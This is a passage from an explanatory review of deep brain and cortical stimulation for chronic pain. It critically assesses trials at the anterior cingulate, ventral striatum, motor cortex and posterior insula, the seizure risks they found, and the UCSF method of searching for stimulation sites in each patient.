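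The target is the dorsal part of the ACC, which lies just above the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the hemispheres. Maslen and colleagues give the settings for four patients who later had seizures. All received 130 pulses per second, each lasting 450 microseconds. The amplitude was 3.5, 6 and 8 milliamperes in three patients and 5 volts in the fourth. At 8 milliamperes, each pulse delivers 3.6 microcoulombs, a large charge for DBS. The Oxford surgeons believe that thalamic and PAG stimulation at 70 pulses per second makes pain worse. The frequency used in the ACC is well above that, so any rule about frequency must depend on the target.

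The team published results in *Targeting the affective component of chronic pain* (2014) and again three years later, when Boccard, Prangnell and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term results of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, described a larger group that probably includes the earlier patients:

| | 2014 report | 2017 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients operated on | 16 | 24 |
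| Received a permanent generator | 15 | 22 |
| Patients with follow-up results | 11 | 12 |
| Average follow-up | 13.2 months | 38.9 months |
| Pain rating (0 to 10) | Below 4 in five patients, one of them free of pain | From 8.0 to 4.27 at six months; 43% lower at one year; as low as 3 in some patients followed for up to 42 months |
| Change in EQ-5D score | Up 20.3% | Down 21% at six months and 30.8% at one year |

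EQ-5D scores moved in opposite directions in the two reports, yet both present the change as better quality of life. A higher score is better on the usual index, but the 2017 figures make sense if the team added up the problems patients reported, so that a lower total is better. That reading fits the results of another questionnaire, the SF-36, which showed physical functioning improving by more than half in both reports.

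At six months the average pain rating had fallen by 47%, a large drop for patients whom drugs had not helped. However, long-term results exist for only 12 of the 24 people who had the operation, and all 12 knew they were receiving stimulation. The benefit was also uneven. Boccard and colleagues report that pain fell by 60% in 83% of the patients. If that means ten of the 12 went from about 8 to about 3.2, the other two must have rated their pain above 9 for the overall average to be 4.27, which is no better than before surgery and perhaps worse.

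Several patients said their pain now felt physically separate from them, and that they could still sense it but had stopped thinking about it. Maslen and colleagues also found that the patients whose pain ratings improved most were not reliably the ones whose quality of life improved most, and they take this as a sign that stimulation mainly affects the emotional side of pain. This is weak evidence, because two noisy measures in a dozen people can easily fail to correlate whatever the treatment does.

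### Seizures and epilepsy

Some of the Oxford patients began having seizures, usually a year or more after surgery. The team stopped offering ACC stimulation in 2014 and asked neurologists to review the patients. Six people had repeated episodes that looked like seizures, according to medical notes and telephone interviews. Doctors attributed one person's episodes to alcohol. Another person's episodes had ended when surgeons removed the device because of an infection. The other four were still having episodes, and in 2015 the neurologists examined them with video and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

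Two of the four had seizures only when stimulation was strong enough. One man began to have trouble finding words a year after surgery, at an amplitude he had previously tolerated. The amplitude that triggered these episodes then fell until any safe setting gave him very little relief. He turned the stimulator off, which stopped the seizures, but within weeks his pain was as bad as before the operation. The other patient had convulsions immediately after surgery, at the very high amplitude that almost eliminated the pain. A slightly lower setting worked for nearly two years before episodes of lip-smacking and lost awareness began, and this patient also gave up stimulation.

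The remaining two developed epilepsy. They kept the amplitude high because they couldn't bear the pain at lower settings, and one patient's seizures went unrecognised for some time. Their seizures became more frequent and more severe. One of the two patients eventually had generalised convulsions despite epilepsy drugs and with the stimulator off. This may have been status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that is a medical emergency.

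The pattern resembles kindling, in which repeated stimulation gradually makes an animal's brain more prone to seizures. It also weakens the main argument for choosing stimulation over cutting, which is that stimulation is reversible, because switching off the stimulators did not stop the epilepsy in these two patients.

If all six patients came from the 22 with permanent implants, the rate was 27%, or 18% counting only the four with confirmed ongoing seizures. Maslen and colleagues put the ordinary risk of seizures around DBS surgery at 0.4% to 2.8%. Brain damage may have made some of the Oxford patients more vulnerable, since two of the four had had strokes, but the other two had pain after spinal conditions or surgery.

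Both patients with epilepsy asked to resume stimulation once doctors had controlled their seizures. One had to stop again when the seizures returned. The other received a new generator that could record brain activity while stimulating, so doctors could measure her seizure threshold and keep the amplitude below it. British regulators allowed this experimental device on compassionate grounds. Before the operation, clinicians held three consultations, some by video call, to check that she understood the risks and had not changed her mind.

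Maslen and colleagues recommend a similar process for anyone considering a new form of DBS. Patients would discuss in detail how a complication such as epilepsy would affect their own lives, ideally with someone who has experienced it. The right choice may differ between two people with the same pain. Maslen and colleagues give the hypothetical examples of a writer who would accept seizures to be able to concentrate again, and a keen driver who would lose her licence. They also worry that people in severe pain will picture life without pain far more vividly than life with epilepsy.

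### Cingulate results since 2024

A French team has since tested ACC stimulation under blinded conditions in the EMOPAIN trial. *Safety and feasibility of deep brain stimulation of the anterior cingulate* (Fontaine, Leplus and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight patients with neuropathic pain on one side of the body. Each had one lead in the sensory thalamus and two in the ACC, one on each side. *Somatotopy of the sensory thalamus*, which covers six of these patients, lists the selection criteria as pain above 6 out of 10 that had lasted more than a year, and high scores for both anxiety and depression.

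Patients had thalamic stimulation alone for one month, then thalamic and ACC stimulation together for three months. In the blinded crossover that followed, they had the ACC stimulator on for three months and off for three months, in random order. They then had a final year of open treatment. Quality of life on the EQ-5D was significantly better than before surgery when ACC stimulation was on (p = 0.039) and at the end of the study (p = 0.034).

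These p-values compare stimulation with the patients' condition before surgery, not with sham. The summary of results gives no figure for the difference between the on and off periods in quality of life or pain intensity. Patients might have improved just as much with the ACC stimulator off, because of the thalamic lead, the extra care or the placebo effect. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of effectiveness than its design might suggest.

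Two of the eight patients had epileptic seizures and one had lasting trouble walking. Fontaine and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the study confirmed the safety of ACC stimulation. That is a generous reading, given that the 25% seizure rate is close to the one in Oxford, although none of the listed complications was the chronic epilepsy seen there. The results are more reassuring about another risk, that stimulation meant to make pain matter less could make patients care less about everything. The team tested memory, planning, recognition of emotions and apathy, and found that no patient's scores changed by more than two standard deviations. This rules out dramatic blunting in these eight people, but a milder change could have gone unnoticed.

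The literature on ACC stimulation remains small. *The cingulum*, a review of surgery at this site, included 24 articles on cingulotomy but only five on ACC stimulation. Early results also may not last. *Efficacy of intracranial surgical treatments for chronic pain* pooled DBS studies across all targets and found that pain had fallen by at least half in 10 of 13 studies at the earliest follow-up, but in only 7 of 19 at the latest.

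Focused ultrasound, which sends sound waves through the skull to alter activity at a chosen spot, may offer a way to test the ACC without surgery. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes a comparison of 40-minute active and sham sessions in patients with chronic pain. Active treatment reduced pain ratings by up to about 60% immediately and by about 33% a week later, far more than sham, with no adverse events. A week is too short to judge a treatment for chronic pain, but the result suggests that changing activity in the ACC can lower an ordinary pain rating and that the effect is not entirely placebo.

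### The ventral striatum trial

In Cleveland, Andre Machado's team chose the ventral striatum for pain after stroke, because a stroke that destroys the sensory thalamus usually spares the circuits for emotion. Surgeons had also already stimulated this region to treat depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. They reach it through the anterior limb of the internal capsule, a sheet of nerve fibres just above it, so the current affects both.

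*Randomized clinical trial of deep brain stimulation for poststroke pain* (Lempka, Malone and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that enrolled ten patients with pain and numbness down one side of the body. Nine completed randomisation. Their pain averaged 8.5 out of 10, and their strokes had occurred an average of 4.7 years earlier.

The procedure dealt with several of the problems that had made earlier DBS studies hard to interpret. Plow, Malone and Machado (2013), in *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral striatum/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, set it out in advance:

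1. Surgeons implanted a lead on each side and waited at least a month before programming, so that any relief from bruising would fade.
2. Clinicians tried different contacts and settings while patients reported changes in pain, suffering, mood and anxiety.
3. They turned the stimulation off for about another month, so that patients would be less likely to recognise it later.
4. Patients had three months of real stimulation and three months of sham at zero volts, in random order. The generator stayed on throughout, so that a check of the device would not reveal which they were getting.
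5. Everyone then received real stimulation openly for 18 months.

The primary endpoint was the Pain Disability Index, on which patients rate how much their pain interferes with their lives. The team thought that a treatment aimed at emotion might help patients live better even if their pain stayed as strong. The protocol set the target at a 40% improvement, whereas Cleveland Clinic's *First Randomized Controlled Trial of DBS for Chronic Pain Shows Promise* (2017) gives it as a 50% improvement in at least half of the patients. Disability did not differ significantly between real and sham stimulation, so the discrepancy matters little. *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation* wrongly describes the failed endpoint as pain intensity rather than disability.

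However, patients were more likely with real stimulation to improve by at least half on two depression scales and on the part of the McGill Pain Questionnaire that covers the emotional quality of pain. Five of the nine said they would have the treatment again for the same benefit. Three serious adverse events were related to DBS: a seizure, an infection and a wound that reopened. All three resolved.

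With nine patients, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on disability. It could also have produced false positives, because the researchers measured many outcomes. If a treatment does nothing and a team tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Cleveland outcomes overlap, so this figure does not apply exactly. Several of them also changed in the direction the hypothesis predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But depression and the emotional side of pain tend to change together, so they hardly count as independent confirmation.

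The result is also harder to interpret because, when no setting changed how a patient felt about the pain, the protocol allowed clinicians to choose one that improved mood or anxiety. For those patients, the trial partly tested DBS for depression, so lower depression scores would not be surprising.

Brain recordings offer some evidence that stimulation affects pain itself. In Cleveland Clinic's *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Ventral Striatal Area for Post-Stroke Pain Syndrome*, researchers measured brain responses while patients waited for a stimulus. Before surgery, the responses were very similar whether patients expected something painful or something harmless. Stimulation changed the response when they expected something harmless, and in patients who benefited, it suppressed a later signal that the researchers associate with anxious anticipation. These changes could mean that patients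 dreaded pain less, but they could also reflect less anxiety in general.

### Does less suffering count as pain relief?

Machado argues that treatments for central pain should aim to reduce suffering or disability instead of pain intensity. The standard definition supports him to some extent. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, so a sensation that has completely lost its unpleasantness is arguably no longer pain, even if the patient still calls it that. Maslen and colleagues similarly describe patients who no longer find their pain aversive as "in an important sense free from pain".

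The Oxford patients' choices are stronger evidence than the definition. Some wanted to continue stimulation despite several seizures a day, which is hard to attribute to politeness towards the surgeon. They clearly valued something it did, but this doesn't show that it changed only the unpleasantness, because they may have feared that the sensation itself would become stronger without it.

Shirvalkar and colleagues doubt that blunting one component of pain can relieve it effectively, because they attribute chronic pain to synchrony between several brain networks. The cingulotomy results are some evidence against this view, though they come from uncontrolled reports.

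The disability result is a more serious problem for Machado's position. If pain had come to matter less, patients should have been able to do more of what it had stopped them doing. Three months may have been too short for people who had been ill for years, and a stroke also causes weakness and numbness that no pain treatment will cure. Still, the team chose to measure disability because it expected a change, so it can't now treat the measure as unimportant.

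Improved mood alone seems a poor reason to claim pain relief. A depressed patient with a painful arm may feel much better on an antidepressant while the arm hurts as much as before. That is worth having, but most people would call it treatment for depression. To claim pain relief, researchers would need to show that the unpleasantness of pain falls by more than the change in mood can explain, or that it falls in patients who were not depressed before treatment. EMOPAIN could not test the latter because it recruited people with high depression scores.

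A single pain rating cannot show whether stimulation has reduced suffering either. If a patient rates intensity at 8 both before and after surgery, but her unpleasantness rating falls by 56%, from 9 to 4, a trial that asks only about intensity would record no change and count her treatment as a failure. If the trial instead asks a general question about her pain, she might answer with a number between the two ratings, and nobody could tell which part had improved. *Single Electrode Deep Brain Stimulation with Dual Targeting at Dual Frequency* criticises the 2014 Oxford report for using measures that give too little weight to the emotional side of pain.

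The published ratings are not fully consistent with the claim that pain intensity stays the same. A registry entry for EMOPAIN, Veeva's *Combined Cingulate and Thalamic DBS for Chronic Refractory Chronic Pain*, says that quality of life in the Oxford patients improved despite only a slight fall in intensity. Yet in the 2017 report, the average rating fell by almost half. In the Cleveland trial, patients on real stimulation were also more likely to improve by at least half on the McGill measure of present pain intensity, although Machado says the gains came without a significant reduction in pain strength. Either stimulation weakens the sensation in some patients, or patients report how much pain bothers them when researchers ask how strong it is. Separate daily ratings of intensity and unpleasantness, during blinded periods of real and sham stimulation, would help distinguish these explanations.

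## Stimulating the motor cortex and the posterior insula

Surgeons can also stimulate the brain to treat pain without putting a lead into it. In motor cortex stimulation, they place electrodes over the strip of cortex that controls voluntary movement, usually on the dura, the tough membrane that covers the brain. A newer target, the posterior insula, does need a deep lead. The insula is a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and its back part receives signals about pain and temperature. Doctors can stimulate both areas through the skull with magnetic pulses, so they can test either target on a patient before surgery.

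### Why stimulate a movement area?

In 1991 Takashi Tsubokawa and colleagues in Japan reported on seven patients with thalamic pain. According to Radic, Beauprie and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Stimulation for Neuropathic Pain*, all seven had good or excellent relief at first and no adverse effects, and the improvement was 80% over two years.

Tsubokawa's team found that stimulating the motor cortex worked better than stimulating the sensory cortex, which Sheldon and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive. The sensory cortex, just behind the motor cortex, would have been the more obvious target because it receives the touch and pain signals that the thalamus relays. Radic and colleagues trace the idea of targeting the motor cortex to earlier work by Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, in which removing sensory cortex did not reduce pain but removing motor cortex afterwards did.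 Removing motor cortex causes weakness or paralysis, so few surgeons followed this up until implants made it possible to stimulate the area instead.

The result is less strange if stimulating the motor cortex relieves pain through the region's connections rather than its role in movement. In animals, the stimulation activates cells in the PAG, and may therefore engage the brain's own pain control. In patients, blood flow to the cingulate cortex rises more in those who get more relief, so the treatment may also make pain less unpleasant. *Anatomo-physiological basis and applied techniques of electrical neuromodulation in chronic pain* combines these two explanations. Opioids may also be involved, since *The Role of the Insula in Chronic Pain and Associated Structural Changes* reports that relief from motor cortex stimulation varies with the availability of opioid receptors in the insula.

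None of this explains why the sensory cortex is a worse target. The change in blood flow may also be a result of the pain relief rather than its cause.

### The operation

The motor cortex contains a map of the body, and the surgeon places the electrodes over the part that corresponds to the painful area, on the opposite side of the brain. For a painful right hand, that is the hand area on the left. Radic and colleagues describe how surgeons at two Canadian hospitals located the hand area on an MRI scan, made a small hole in the skull and slid a strip with four contacts onto the dura. The surgeons then passed current through the strip to check that the intended muscles moved. For patients who had lost an arm or the use of it, they relied on the patient's report of a twitch in the missing or paralysed hand.

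Moving the muscles is only a way to find the site. The motor threshold is the lowest amplitude that produces movement, and treatment stays below it. The Canadian team set the stimulator to 50 pulses per second at 70% of the threshold, so a patient whose hand twitched at 5 volts would receive 3.5 volts.

Patients feel nothing at that level of stimulation, so motor cortex stimulation is much easier to test against sham than stimulation of the sensory thalamus, where the pulses cause tingling. The electrode also stays outside the brain tissue, although bleeding inside the skull, infection and lasting neurological damage can still occur.

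### Results with and without blinding

A review of work published up to 2006 found that 54% of 117 patients with central pain had more than 40% pain relief, as did 68% of 44 patients with trigeminal neuropathic pain (facial pain after nerve damage). Both Farrell and colleagues and *Deep brain stimulation versus motor cortex stimulation for neuropathic pain* cite these figures. The latter also cites an analysis of facial pain in which 84 of 100 patients had at least 40% relief, but all 100 had already passed a stimulation test. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Motor cortex stimulation*, pooled 12 studies with 198 patients and found an average improvement of 46.5% in trigeminal neuropathic pain, 35.2% in post-stroke pain, 34.1% in phantom limb pain and 29.8% in pain after injury to the nerves of the arm.

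These are respectable results for patients whom drugs had failed, but most of the patients knew that their stimulator was on. The blinded trials look less favourable:

| Trial | Patients | Each blinded period | Open stimulation first? | Real stimulation compared with sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velasco (2008) | 11 | One month | Yes | Significantly less pain |
| Lefaucheur (2009) | 13 in the crossover | One month | Yes | No reliable difference |
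| Radic and colleagues | 12, of whom 6 finished | 12 weeks | No | No significant difference in pain |
| Hamani and colleagues (2021), in *Motor cortex stimulation for chronic neuropathic pain* | 18 | Three months | No | 41.4% probability of response |

Jean-Pascal Lefaucheur's trial in France shows how much blinding can matter. In the blinded phase, two scores on the McGill Pain Questionnaire were lower with the stimulator on, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. When the same patients later knew the stimulator was on, their pain ratings fell by an average of 48%, and 60% had a good or satisfactory result.

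Radic and colleagues suspect that the earlier positive trials, including Velasco's, were not fully blinded. Patients in those trials had already used the stimulator openly and might have unconsciously learned to tell when it was on. The early test may also have selected people who respond strongly to placebo. The Canadian trial therefore began the blinded comparison without any open period. It compared a "high" setting, on for ten minutes and off for two hours (nearly two hours of stimulation a day), with a "low" setting, on for one minute and off for six hours (about four minutes a day).

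The high setting did not lower pain ratings, and two quality-of-life scores were worse on it. The team stopped the trial early because the patients were very dissatisfied. Radic and colleagues argue that more patients would probably not have changed the result, since there was no trend in favour of stimulation. But the trial included only six people, and because all of them had pain in the arm or hand, it provides little evidence about facial pain. The researchers also consider a nocebo effect, the reverse of placebo, because they had told patients plainly that the treatment might not work.

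The patients' later experience is harder to dismiss as placebo. Two of the six asked for a new battery after nearly six and seven years because their pain had worsened when the old one ran out, even though their pain ratings had never improved. Either the stimulation had an effect that the ratings didn't capture, or the patients realised that the battery was flat and expected to feel worse.

The largest trial in the table, from Brazil, is the hardest to interpret. Hamani and colleagues counted a patient as a responder if pain fell by at least 30% or by two points. They report a 41.4% probability of response to real stimulation "versus" sham, and summarise this as about 40% of patients responding. If 41.4% is the share of patients who responded to real stimulation, it has to be compared with the share who responded to sham. If it is the probability that real stimulation beats sham, it is below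 50%. Either way, it is not good evidence that the treatment works for the group as a whole.

Seven of the 18 patients responded in the long term. Five of the seven had facial pain, phantom limb pain or complex regional pain syndrome, a severe pain that can follow an injury to a limb. Of the 11 who did not respond, eight had post-stroke pain or torn nerves in the arm. Hamani and colleagues calculate that patients with the favourable diagnoses had a nearly 100% chance of responding, but they identified those diagnoses from the results of the same 18 people. The pattern needs to hold in new patients before anyone relies on it.

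Seizures are the main risk specific to this target. In the Canadian trial, two of the 12 patients dropped out because of seizures in which part of the body jerked, and a third dropped out from anxiety after having one while clinicians were measuring her motor threshold. A quarter of the patients therefore had seizures, as high as the rate with ACC stimulation, but the outlook seems better. Sheldon and colleagues describe these seizures as almost always reversible. Jaimie Henderson and colleagues, who linked them mainly to stimulation at 70 to 90 pulses per second, saw no chronic epilepsy in the patients affected.

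### Slow onset and carry-over

Supporters of motor cortex stimulation have a reasonable explanation for its weak results in blinded trials. Pain relief may take weeks to build up and may carry over into the sham period, so a crossover trial with short periods would underestimate it.

Stimulation would eventually reduce a hypothetical patient's pain by 4 points on the NRS. Every four weeks, she gains half of the remaining benefit if the stimulator is on, or loses half of what she has gained if it is off. Her pain is therefore 2 points below its starting level after four weeks of real stimulation, and still 1 point below it after four more weeks of sham. Researchers who measured her pain at the end of each period would find a difference of only 1 point between real and sham stimulation, although the full benefit would be 4 points.

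| Length of each period | Difference if real stimulation comes first | Difference if sham comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 weeks | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 weeks | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The trial detects most of the true effect when each period lasts 12 weeks but almost none of it when each lasts two, particularly in patients who start with real stimulation. An open-label period beforehand also reduces the measured effect, because all patients enter the blinded phase with relief already built up.

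Researchers can look for carry-over by comparing the sham periods of the two groups. If patients who had real stimulation first have less pain on sham than those who started with sham, some of the effect probably carried over. But this compares different people, and a trial with six patients in each group has almost no chance of detecting a moderate difference. Researchers can instead compare the groups on the first period alone, which removes carry-over but discards half of the data and the comparison within each patient.

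Carry-over makes a real effect look smaller, so it can't explain why Velasco's trial was positive. It also doesn't explain the negative trials as a group. If carry-over had masked a large benefit, the trials with three-month periods should have given clearly better results than those with one-month periods, and they didn't. This comparison is rough because the patients and settings differed, but slow onset now looks like a partial explanation at best.

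Longer periods also do not rule out relief from the operation itself. In seven of Hamani's 18 patients, pain fell substantially after surgeons inserted the electrodes and before any stimulation. The Canadian team randomised all but one of its patients within two weeks of surgery, so any such relief would have lasted into the first blinded period whatever the stimulation setting. Hamani and colleagues found that patients with this early relief were especially likely to respond to stimulation later. They treat early relief as a useful predictor, but it would also predict who responds to placebo.

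### The case for the posterior insula

The posterior insula is more obviously connected with pain than the motor cortex is. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites recordings from electrodes inside the brain, in which the earliest response to a painful laser pulse on the skin came from this region. It is also one of the very few places in the brain where low-frequency stimulation can cause pain.

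Stimulating the insula can produce pain, but researchers hope that a different pattern of pulses will suppress its activity and relieve pain. *The Role of the Insula in Chronic Pain and Associated Structural Changes* proposes that damage to the pathway from the spinal cord deprives the insula of its normal input and makes it overactive. It also notes that both lesions and electrical stimulation of the insula can reduce pain. This explanation for persistent pain would fit neuropathic pain well, but it remains a hypothesis.

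### Selecting patients with magnetic pulses

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a clinician holds a coil against the patient's scalp and passes brief, strong pulses of current through it. Each pulse creates a magnetic field that crosses the skull painlessly and induces a small current in the brain below. Ordinary coils reach the motor cortex easily, and doctors have used them both to treat pain and to judge who might benefit from a motor cortex implant. The insula lies deeper and needs a special coil, which inevitably also stimulates some of the tissue above the insula.

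A team at the University of São Paulo tested magnetic stimulation of the insula in patients with two kinds of neuropathic pain. In patients with central pain after a stroke or spinal cord injury, it raised the temperature at which heat began to hurt but did not reduce their existing pain more than sham stimulation did. Results were better in patients with damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. *Posterior-superior insular deep transcranial magnetic stimulation alleviates peripheral neuropathic pain* (Dongyang, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) reports relief in a sham-controlled crossover trial of 31 such patients.

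The team then offered implants to people who had responded. The registry entry, Veeva's *Posterior superior insula deep brain stimulation in refractory peripheral neuropathic pain patients*, sets the requirement at more than 50% relief from real magnetic stimulation but not from sham. This filter is sensible because it spares people an operation if the target seems not to work for them, and it should exclude many strong placebo responders. But pain fluctuates, so some patients will pass by chance because they had a good week during the real treatment and a bad one during sham. Relief from a few sessions of magnetic pulses also may not predict the effect of a lead that stimulates the brain for years.

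The resulting trial can't show how well the magnetic test screens patients, because everyone in it had passed. To find out, researchers would also have to implant leads in people who had failed the test, and few surgeons or patients would want that.

### The São Paulo trial

*Insula Deep Brain Stimulation for Neuropathic Pain* (Dongyang, Cunha, Lapa and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten patients, eight of them men, aged 31 to 67. Surgeons implanted leads in the upper part of the posterior insula, the same area targeted with magnetic pulses. Patients then had three months of real stimulation and three of sham in random order, with both patients and assessors blinded. Only the patients were blinded for the next three months, and the final six months were open-label. The primary outcome was the proportion of patients whose average pain fell by at least 30% from baseline.

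Given the model and the data from ten patients, the main result is an 82.3% posterior probability that real stimulation produces more responders than sham. In Bayesian statistics, researchers assign an initial probability to each possible value of the effect, then use the data to update those probabilities.

The 82.3% figure is the probability that real stimulation is better than sham, not the share of patients who responded or the size of the benefit. In a large enough trial, a treatment that helped only one extra patient in a hundred could have a high probability of being better than sham. This trial was tiny, and a difference of a few responders can produce a similar figure. In an invented example, five of ten patients respond to real stimulation and three of ten to sham. If the researchers begin with no view about either rate and treat the two results as if they came from separate groups,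 the probability that real stimulation is better is about 81%. Two extra responders are encouraging, but few doctors would recommend brain surgery on that basis.

The abstract also gives a 95% credible interval of 10% to 130% for the difference in responder rates, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. The upper limit is impossible because two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. The lower limit doesn't fit either, because it would make the probability that the difference is above zero at least 95%, not 82.3%. The interval must describe some other quantity, perhaps a relative change or a value inside the statistical model, or else contain an error. It is unclear which, so the interval can't be used to judge how large the benefit might be.

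A conference abstract on the same trial, *Insula deep brain stimulation for refractory neuropathic pain treatment* (Cunha, Dongyang and colleagues, 2025), describes the 82.3% as the likelihood of achieving the primary outcome with active stimulation. A reader would naturally take that to mean that about eight in ten patients improved. The journal article's wording is more precise and makes a weaker claim. The abstract also reports an average pain reduction of 81.3% in long-term responders, which leaves out everyone who did not respond.

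Other results were consistent with the main one. The probability that pain interfered less with patients' lives was above 95% during follow-up, especially for sleep and mood, and quality of life was significantly better with real stimulation than with sham. There were no major adverse events, but with only ten patients, a complication that affects one person in ten would go unseen about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Dongyang and colleagues describe the treatment as potentially useful and call for a larger trial, which seems right.

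### The Virginia trial

The University of Virginia is testing insula stimulation with a different way of choosing patients. UVA Health says the team plans to enrol 12 people with refractory neuropathic pain and admit them to hospital with temporary electrodes in the brain. The electrodes run along the insula from front to back, according to TrialX's *Insula Neuromodulation for Chronic Neuropathic Pain*. The team stimulates each part in turn to find where, if anywhere, the patient gets relief, and records brain activity to look for signals that accompany pain.

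Patients who respond then receive a permanent DBS system, followed by three months of stimulation and three months of sham in random order. The São Paulo team chose its site in advance and selected patients who responded there, whereas the Virginia team lets the site vary between patients, which could help people whose best site lies further forward. *Precision-guided multi-site insular deep brain stimulation for refractory neuropathic pain* (Segerdahl, Deli and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford, takes up the idea of stimulating more than one site in the insula.

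Like any early test, the hospital stage can select patients who improved only because of the insertion and exclude those whose relief would have taken longer to develop. The blinded stage should identify the first group, but it can't bring back the patients who were excluded. The trial began in November 2022, and BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry says the main measurements are due to be completed in June 2026 and the whole study in June 2027. The entry still lists the trial as recruiting, so the evidence for stimulating the insula rests for now on the ten patients in São Paulo.

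### Choosing among the targets

No trial has randomly assigned patients to different targets and followed them long enough to show which works best. Farrell and colleagues note that surgeons have often discussed comparing motor cortex stimulation with DBS, but that good studies have not followed. A team therefore has to start from the patient's diagnosis and anatomy when choosing a target, and the evidence for that choice comes mostly from uncontrolled studies.

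The case for stimulating the motor cortex is strongest in facial neuropathic pain. Patients with this pain had the highest response rate in the open series and were among the long-term responders in Hamani's trial. The face area is also easy to reach with an electrode because it lies on the outer surface of the brain, while the leg area lies in the gap between the hemispheres. For damage to nerves elsewhere in the body, the posterior insula is worth considering within a trial if magnetic stimulation there has helped. Stimulation of the PAG and PVG has long been used for nociceptive pain, but it has not been adequately compared with sham stimulation.

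Post-stroke pain is harder to treat, especially if the stroke has destroyed the sensory thalamus. Motor cortex stimulation has helped some of these patients in open series, but they did badly in the Brazilian trial. The alternatives are the PVG, which the Oxford series supports, or the ventral striatum, where blinded stimulation seemed to improve mood and suffering but not disability. Surgeons have tried stimulating the ACC for pain across much of the body, but given the epilepsy seen in Oxford, this seems hard to justify before safer options have failed.

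When two targets are equally plausible, the choice should depend on risk and ease of testing. That usually favours the motor cortex, because the electrode stays outside the brain and a magnetic coil can give some idea of the effect beforehand. The patient also can't feel the pulses, so a team can run a blinded test on that patient instead of relying on average results. *Motor cortex stimulation for long-term relief of chronic neuropathic pain* (2006) describes how Dirk Rasche and colleagues in Germany did this with 17 patients and identified six who did not respond. The test needs to last long enough for slow relief to appear and fade. With three months of real stimulation and three of sham for each target, testing two targets in one patient would take a year.

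## Finding the right site in each patient

Comparing two targets through permanent electrodes can take a year, and the patient keeps an electrode in the target that failed. With stereo-EEG, a team can test a dozen or more sites in under two weeks. Surgeons insert several thin electrodes deep into the brain, clinicians record and stimulate through them during a hospital stay, and the surgeons then remove them. The method comes from epilepsy treatment, where doctors use it to find where seizures begin. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) uses it to decide where to place each pain patient's permanent electrodes.

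### Why search in each patient?

Surgeons have long tested leads for about a week before implanting a generator, but only after choosing the target. They could use the test only to decide whether to keep the lead, and if the test failed, trying another target required another operation.

In *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, the UCSF team argues for a wider search for stimulation sites because earlier targets addressed only one dimension of pain, such as bodily sensation, and surgeons used them in patients whose pain had very different causes. In its trial description, UCSF adds that a better-chosen site might also affect aspects of pain involving mood, motivation, attention and memory.

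This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. If thalamic stimulation helps one patient and not another, the best site may differ between them, or the first patient may have had a placebo response or been about to improve anyway. To show that patients need different sites, researchers have to test several sites repeatedly in the same person.

The first four pain patients at UCSF all had electrodes in the same two regions, the ACC and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. The team later added a search for the best sites in each patient, which *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* acknowledges takes more labour and money. Nobody knows whether a region whose activity reveals a patient's pain is also a good place to stimulate, so the team looks for the two kinds of site separately.

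### Ten days of recording and stimulation

*Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (Leriche, Wozny and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in five UCSF patients with refractory neuropathic pain, three women and two men aged 51 to 67. Surgeons inserted up to nine temporary electrodes in each patient through small drilled holes and bolted them to the skull. Most of the electrodes were 1.1 millimetres thick and had 8 to 14 contacts spaced 5 millimetres apart. A 14-contact electrode therefore covers about 65 millimetres and can pass through several regions on its way to a deep target, so nine electrodes could sample 10 to 16 candidate regions.

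The candidates included most of the targets already discussed: the thalamus, the PAG, the insula, the ACC and the sensory and motor cortex. The team also sampled the middle part of the cingulate cortex, the subgenual cingulate (a lower part that surgeons have stimulated for depression) and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in movement, habit and motivation. The selection varied between patients. One patient with post-stroke pain, pictured in a 2020 review by Shirvalkar and colleagues, had electrodes in eight places: the subgenual cingulate and the ACC on both sides, the sensory thalamus on the right, and the front insula, back insula and ventral striatum on the left.

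For the next ten days the team alternated between recording and stimulating. To find brain activity that varies with pain, researchers need recordings from when the patient hurts more and when she hurts less. The 2020 review recommends at least ten pain reports, and preferably many more, with about half an hour of recording around each. It also warns that patients tire of the questions, which can come more than 50 times a day, and suggests they practise the questionnaires at home before surgery.

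The clearest description of the stimulation tests comes from a related UCSF trial for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Lee, Kist and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive brain mapping identifies personalized therapeutic neuromodulation targets that suppress OCD network activity*, report on its first patient, a woman in her twenties with 12 temporary electrodes. They tested her in three phases:

1. Clinicians gave bursts of 1 to 30 seconds, at 1 to 6 milliamperes, and ruled out sites that caused involuntary movements, excessive elation or brain activity that might lead to a seizure.
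2. They stimulated the remaining sites for five minutes each while she rated her symptoms. Six looked promising.
3. They tested those six for 20 minutes at a time, repeatedly and in random order, with sham trials mixed in. Neither she nor the clinicians with her knew which site was active.

Two of the six sites, both in the right ventral capsule near the ventral striatum, produced the most improvement in the third phase. The corresponding site on the left helped less reliably. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because the electrodes on the right lay slightly further from the midline.

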